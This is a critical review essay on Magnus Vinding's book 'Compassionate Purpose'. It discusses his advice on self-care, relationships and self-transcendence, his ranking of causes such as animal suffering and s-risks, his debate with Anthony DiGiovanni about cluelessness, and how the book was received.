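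Relationships are harder to improve with a routine. Vinding describes Elena, who has dinner with childhood friends while they plan their annual holiday. She laughs along but keeps thinking about what else she could do with her time and money. She says nothing, because she doesn't want to spoil the evening, and drives home wondering whether her friends care about suffering at all.

The next day Elena calls her closest friend from the group and explains how she felt, without blaming anyone. The friend listens, and they agree that Elena is under no pressure to come and can keep her spending low if she does. Vinding calls compromises like this "70 percent solutions", and warns that some conflicts between values and relationships may have no satisfying solution.

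The phone call helps with Elena's loneliness more than with her moral question, since she still has to decide whether the trip is worth the money. Its help also depends on having a friend who is willing to listen. But Elena had wrongly assumed that speaking up would only produce an awkward silence. Vinding thinks people often expect others to see their struggles when they aren't obvious from the outside.

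He also asks people like Elena to value their friends for qualities other than agreement. Someone who is kind to her family or makes everyone laugh may be a good friend without sharing Elena's priorities. If Elena wants her friends to support her goals, she should be willing to support theirs.

### Self-transcendence

Elena's worries are partly about herself and whether she can justify what she does. Many religious traditions recommend loosening this preoccupation with oneself. Vinding calls this loosening "self-transcendence". Its outer kind is dedicating one's life to a larger purpose, which the rest of the book is about. Chapter 12 covers the inner kind, a change in how a person relates to her own thoughts and sense of self.

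The skill he values most here is "decentering", observing thoughts and feelings without identifying with them. Someone who notices "I am having the thought that I'm a failure" has a little distance from that thought. Vinding cites studies that link decentering to less anxiety and depression and more willingness to help people in distress. It may also make self-scrutiny easier, since criticism of a belief hurts less when a person doesn't treat the belief as part of herself.

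Vinding rejects the stronger claim that self-transcendence leads to moral excellence without further effort. In his experience, the people who promote it most strongly often aren't especially committed to reducing suffering. He acknowledges that this impression is anecdotal, but he also identifies specific ways self-transcendence can go wrong.

The first is passivity, because a person who lets go of all striving also lets go of the desire to help. Vinding cites some evidence that mindfulness can weaken people's intentions to make up for harm they have done, and a study in which meditation reduced motivation for mundane tasks. He also cites research in which mindfulness modestly increased helpful behaviour, so he treats the negative findings as a reason to be careful about what one lets go of.

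Another danger is anti-intellectualism, the belief that conceptual thinking has little value or gets in the way of wisdom. A person needs concepts to compare the interests of a neighbour with those of a million distant animals, and she can't work out which project helps more from compassion alone. Quieting the mind can still be a relief after hours of worrying.

Vinding therefore recommends combining decentering with a clear identity as a moral and compassionate person. He cites research in which people with a clear sense of self tend to have more self-control and better relationships. This advice is in some tension with his chapter on hidden motives, because a person who is proud of being compassionate has more to lose by discovering that she chose a project for status. Vinding expects a secure identity to make people less defensive. That seems plausible if the identity includes being willing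 to find out that one was wrong, but most of his evidence is correlational.

### Are friends, rest and humour only tools?

Vinding recommends sleep, rest, friendship and humour largely because they help people reduce suffering. He jokes that we sometimes have a "pragmatic obligation" to crack jokes for the greater good.

One objection is that this treats the good things in life as tools. If Elena calls her friend because friendship protects her productivity, the friend has reason to feel used, even if the call goes well and Elena never mentions her reason.

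Vinding says we should value the people close to us as ends in themselves, whatever they contribute to the world. He also warns against making moral calculations when a partner needs support, and says that reducing extreme suffering isn't the only thing that matters. Elena can therefore call her friend just because she cares about her.

Teo Ajantaival, Vinding's colleague at the Center for Reducing Suffering who commented extensively on the book, has a related answer. He argues that it can be counterproductive to think of valuable things as "merely instrumental" in everyday life, and prefers to speak of their "positive roles". Even someone who ultimately cares only about suffering may need friendship, play and rest as much as anyone else. These things can help her without her consciously using them as means, just as children learn social skills through play without thinking about what they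 will need in ten years.

This answers the practical side of the objection well. A person who keeps checking whether an evening with friends is useful will enjoy it less and probably gain less from it. But Ajantaival's argument changes how she should think about the evening more than it changes why the evening ultimately has value. If a friend became chronically ill and needed much of her time, the friendship might stop helping her work. A purely suffering-focused view would still count the friend's suffering, but it would give her no basic reason to put this friend ahead of a stranger who was suffering more.

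Vinding's reply goes further, because the sick friend matters in her own right. But he wants impartial concern for everyone, and strangers matter in their own right too. To explain why Elena should sit with her friend when she could relieve worse suffering elsewhere, he would have to say that friendship creates special obligations, or appeal again to the benefits of being a loyal person. His position allows for special obligations, but he doesn't say how much they should weigh against extreme suffering.

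## How does the book fit Vinding's views on priorities, and how was it received?

In chapter 14, Vinding discusses where people should direct their effort and names causes, policies and organisations worth supporting. He declines to rank the causes, although he came much closer to doing so in his earlier books.

### What the book recommends

Vinding suggests comparing causes by their scope (how many beings suffer and how badly), neglectedness (how few people and how little money go to them) and tractability (how much difference extra effort would make). He thinks reducing animal suffering in the near term scores quite well on all three. S-risks could involve far more suffering, but it is less clear what anyone can do about them. He expects reasonable people to disagree about how to weigh these considerations. In any case, he wants people to spread out over several causes, because talents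 differ and any estimate of the best cause may be wrong.

For human suffering, he recommends cheap protection against parasitic diseases, such as bed nets for malaria, and wider access to pain relief. He reports that around 80 percent of people worldwide lack adequate access to relief for moderate or severe pain, although it costs little. He also wants people with cluster headaches, which cause excruciating pain around the eye, to be legally allowed to use psychedelics that may prevent attacks. He believes that work on animals generally reduces more suffering for the same effort, but that a lot of charitable and public money can only go to humans, and someone should make sure it does as much good as possible.

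By Vinding's figures, more than 20 billion land animals and around 200 billion fish live on factory farms at any given time. He sees particular promise in banning octopus and insect farming before these industries grow, because established industries are hard to roll back. He also recommends avoiding animal products, partly because people who eat animals tend to care less about them. For outreach, he cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which material about farmed animals reduced how much meat people said they ate or intended to eat, at least in the short term. He concedes that the effect on what they actually eat may be modest.

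Most animals live in the wild, where many starve or die of disease. Vinding points to rabies vaccination, contraception that prevents famine, and ambulances for injured animals. These programmes show that people can sometimes help wild animals safely, though they reach very few of the more than a trillion wild vertebrates.

To reduce s-risks, Vinding recommends getting more people to research them and reducing conditions that make the worst outcomes more likely, such as fanaticism, large-scale conflict and totalitarian rule. Proportional representation and better screening of aspiring leaders for traits like sadism might help. Most work on s-risks has dealt with conflicts involving advanced AI. He mentions efforts to make AI systems better at cooperating, but he calls the best approach an open question.

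Someone unsure which of these causes to choose can build general capacity, for example by saving money to donate later or helping others find a role. They can also test a career through an internship before committing to it. Vinding thinks learning and reflection are often the main bottleneck. Many people can remember an early plan to help that now looks poor, and he sees no reason to assume their current plans are much better.

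That argument will be just as true in ten years, so a person who relied on it alone would never act. Vinding thinks most people have the opposite problem, an "eagerness bias" towards doing something at once, but his only evidence is his own experience. His answer in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) was more useful. He argued that people should act on their views while continuing to update them.

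### What changed from the earlier books

Much of this advice already appeared in Vinding's short introduction *Effective Altruism* (2018, revised 2022). He recommended promoting concern for suffering, reducing s-risks, extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, and doing research. He also called a healthy life the precondition for effective altruism in the last chapter. The revised edition contains the phrase "compassionate purpose" and lists the new book as forthcoming, so he had planned it for at least four years.

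In 2018 Vinding gave a reason for putting values first. If 10<sup>30</sup> beings each live for a hundred years, and their civilisation accepts one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of bliss, they will endure more than 10<sup>28</sup> years of the worst suffering in total. A civilisation that refused any such trade would avoid all of it. The calculation shows how much might depend on people's values, but not how far an essay or a conversation today can change the values of a distant civilisation.

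Vinding was also more willing to rank causes in 2020. He cited an estimate that giving $1,000 to leading animal charities would spare more than 4,000 beings from life on a factory farm, and thought even 400 would be a remarkable result. But he thought it was probably "significantly better" to fund research and efforts to increase concern for all sentient beings, mainly because of their long-term effects. *Compassionate Purpose* presents these options side by side. It also gives human suffering its own section, whereas the practical half of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* had no chapter on it.

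Vinding's presentation may have changed more than his views. He still says that s-risks plausibly deserve substantial priority, and his case for building general capacity is close to his 2020 argument for research and advocacy. A list of options suits a book for readers with different talents and moral views, but it is less helpful to someone deciding where to donate now.

The advice on self-care has grown the most. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* had a seven-page chapter on self-investment, which recommended sleep, leisure, a presentable appearance, self-forgiveness, and compassion in place of empathic distress. In *Effective Altruism* (2018), Vinding had organised similar advice around four traditional Hindu goals: ethical conduct, secure means, pleasure and close relationships, and freedom from suffering. The new book covers all of these in detail and draws on psychological research, whereas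 the 2018 chapter relied mostly on the Hindu scheme.

His tone on effort has shifted too. In 2020, Vinding thought it better to work steadily at 80 percent of one's capacity than at 99 percent with a high risk of burnout. He also advised against demanding much of others, citing a study in which people were willing to give more when less was demanded. In the new book he still warns against overwork, but he adds that people may believe helping well is undemanding because that belief is convenient. He suggests that a person's level of effort might be her main bottleneck. He also argues for ambition, because a very high income adds little to the wellbeing of someone already comfortable, while a larger contribution can reach many more beings.

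Vinding uses the distinction between "harmonious" and "obsessive" passion to reconcile hard work with health. People with a harmonious passion are strongly committed but remain in control, and their work leaves room for the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel compelled to work and tie their self-esteem to it. In one study of health care workers, harmonious passion predicted less burnout even after accounting for hours worked. However, exhaustion may itself make people feel less in control, which could explain part of the link.

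### Aims and habits

An invented example shows why Vinding ranks choosing the right aim above good habits. A campaigner does 1,000 hours of productive work a year. Better sleep and fewer distractions would raise this to 1,300. Her current project prevents 10 days of extreme suffering per hour of work, and another project would prevent 30. The table shows the days prevented in a year.

| | Current habits | Better habits |
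|---|---|---|
| Current project | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Better project | 30,000 | 39,000 |

Better habits alone add 3,000 days, while changing projects adds 20,000. The hours in a week are limited, but one project can be several times as effective as another. If her current project did more harm than good, working longer hours on it would make things worse.

The result depends on how much the projects differ. In 2020, Vinding endorsed an argument by Brian Tomasik, who also writes about reducing suffering. Tomasik argues that the expected effects of most projects don't differ by several orders of magnitude, because uncertainty and side effects narrow the gap. If the second project prevented only 12 days per hour, switching would add 2,000 days, less than she would gain from better habits. She can also be much more confident that sleep will help her than that she has found a better project.

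Vinding made the related point in 2018 that a person's current work is unlikely to matter more than everything she will do in the rest of her life, so she shouldn't ruin her health for it. Putting aims before habits is therefore good advice for a healthy person who has never compared causes, but poor advice for someone close to collapse.

### Acting without a forecast

Any of these projects could also backfire. Vinding acknowledges that helping farmed animals might harm wild animals or increase s-risks. Some writers go further and argue that we have no idea whether any action's total long-run effects are good or bad, a problem they call cluelessness. Vinding is sceptical of this claim, but he has written two essays on what would follow if it were true.

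His practical case for virtues can't solve the problem, because it relies on honesty and other virtues reducing suffering on average, which someone who can't estimate total effects can't know. *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* therefore offers reasons for virtue that don't depend on results. We may want to be compassionate people, or find it intuitively wrong to be indifferent to suffering. We might also want to live in a society where people have these virtues, which on some moral theories gives us a reason to have them ourselves.

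Vinding imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale. The general can stop them immediately, but he can't predict the consequences over the coming centuries, so the moral theories he favours give him no guidance. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. Vinding takes this as some support for a virtue-based view, but notes that it equally supports other views that imply the same thing, such as a simple duty to stop atrocities.

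Cluelessness even removes one objection to insisting on good character. Someone unable to estimate the results of their actions can't excuse bad character by saying it sometimes has better results.

Getting from compassion to effectiveness is harder. Vinding argues that if we could save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from a horrible death, saving the 1,000 would be more virtuous, and that giving to a charity with a strong record would be more virtuous than giving to one picked at random. These judgments are plausible, but they require a person to count some effects and leave out others, and the virtue of compassion doesn't determine which.

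In his earlier essay, Vinding suggests counting the consequences we can realistically assess. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident in a moral view that counts every consequence and 5 percent confident in one that counts only the assessable ones. If the first view provides no guidance, she has reason to follow the second, even though she thinks it much less likely to be right. Vinding leaves open exactly where to draw the line between consequences that count and those that don't.

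Vinding is responding mainly to Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of forum posts on the problem and whom Vinding thanks in the book as a donor to his center. DiGiovanni argues that we are unaware of so many possible consequences that there may be no fact about which of two actions has better expected results. If so, altruism that tries to weigh everyone's interests impartially would give no guidance.

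In replies on the forum, Vinding objected that impartiality doesn't require anyone to count every consequence. A judge can be impartial by applying the same principles to everyone, and a donor by dividing a resource equally among the people she can reach. He thinks DiGiovanni makes effective altruism look too brittle, as if it would fail unless it accounted for all consequences.

DiGiovanni answered that his intended readers almost never justify their work in these ways. He also thinks that any limit on which consequences count will be arbitrary, and that different limits can favour opposite actions. Vinding conceded that he had been wrong to describe the disputed assumption as consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. He still maintained that DiGiovanni's conclusion holds only if all the other kinds of impartiality are wholly implausible.

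In a longer reply, *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni agrees that it seems right to help a stranger in torment even without knowing the total effects. But he finds it "suspiciously convenient" when people discover that their reasoning was confused and then continue the same projects. He trusts this intuition only when an action looks good overall within some natural category of beings and has no large, unclear side effects that are about as foreseeable as the benefits.

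Donating to research on more humane slaughter of invertebrates passes his test. He is less sure about vegan advocacy, because less farming could mean more plant growth and therefore more wild animals that suffer. The efforts he knows of to prevent suffering in digital minds fail the test. He adds that if torture is terrible wherever it happens, it seems arbitrary to help only nearby victims.

Vinding's position is persuasive about emergencies, where DiGiovanni largely accepts it. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, also allows that virtues such as compassion still matter. The virtue-based approach can support pain relief for a dying patient without any long-range forecast. It gives much less guidance on s-risks. Compassion may lead a person to care about future victims, but she still needs some forecast to know what would help them.

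### Endorsements and independent responses

Vinding lists eleven endorsements of the book on his website. The philosopher Peter Singer calls its answer "realistic, and yet inspiring". Christopher Germer, who co-developed a training programme in self-compassion, praises its analysis of the research, and Steven Hayes, a co-developer of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, calls it "serious and thoughtful". Only Jonathan Balcombe, who writes about animals, hints at disagreement, telling readers that they may not accept every argument but will come away better informed.

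Authors usually ask for endorsements and choose which ones to print, so the endorsements are weak evidence of how critical readers would judge the book. Several specialists in compassion and therapy were willing to recommend it, but none of the endorsers assesses a particular argument or study. Singer also knew Vinding's work already, having given him feedback on *Effective Altruism*.

The comments under Vinding's announcement on the EA Forum are more spontaneous. One reader, who had reached chapter 11, praised the book's rigour and its many citations. The reader who changed their sleep after seeing a draft chapter wrote that one of Vinding's free books had brought them to effective altruism two years earlier. They now work full-time on trying to improve others' lives. Vinding hopes to have this kind of influence, but this reader already admired his writing, and people who got nothing from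 the book had less reason to comment.

Marc Bekoff, who wrote *The Animal Manifesto*, interviewed Vinding for Psychology Today in May 2026 in *The Importance of Compassionate Ethics*. He asked why Vinding wrote the book, whom he hoped to reach and whether he was hopeful. Vinding said the book grew partly out of his own struggles, and that he also wanted to reach people who feel overwhelmed by suffering. Bekoff didn't challenge any of his claims. He had also endorsed the book, in words that closely match the opening of his article, so the interview reads more like a friendly introduction than an independent review.

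There seems to be no detailed critical review of *Compassionate Purpose*. A reader who had finished the first part of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* reviewed that book on the EA Forum and felt "persuaded, not explained to". The reviewer complained that Vinding made no major concessions to rival moral views, fell back on a milder version of his position whenever an argument ran into trouble, and listed many biases against focusing on suffering but hardly any in its favour. The reviewer was still glad to have read it and became more convinced that extreme suffering is very bad, though not that nothing could outweigh it.

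The new book largely addresses this complaint on practical questions. Vinding admits that he can't say which cause is best, that meditation can have drawbacks, and that his own motives for writing may be mixed. He also warns against seeing everything as broken.

He concedes less about values. In chapter 13 he lists thirteen unpleasant topics and asks whether readers avoid them because the truth would be inconvenient. For example, he asks whether social and emotional needs keep people from considering whether anything can outweigh extreme suffering. He doesn't ask whether someone who has built a career and a circle of friends around reducing suffering might have similar reasons to keep believing that nothing can. He considers bias in both directions only when he discusses uncertainty, where he asks whether people play it down because they want to act or exaggerate it to excuse doing nothing.
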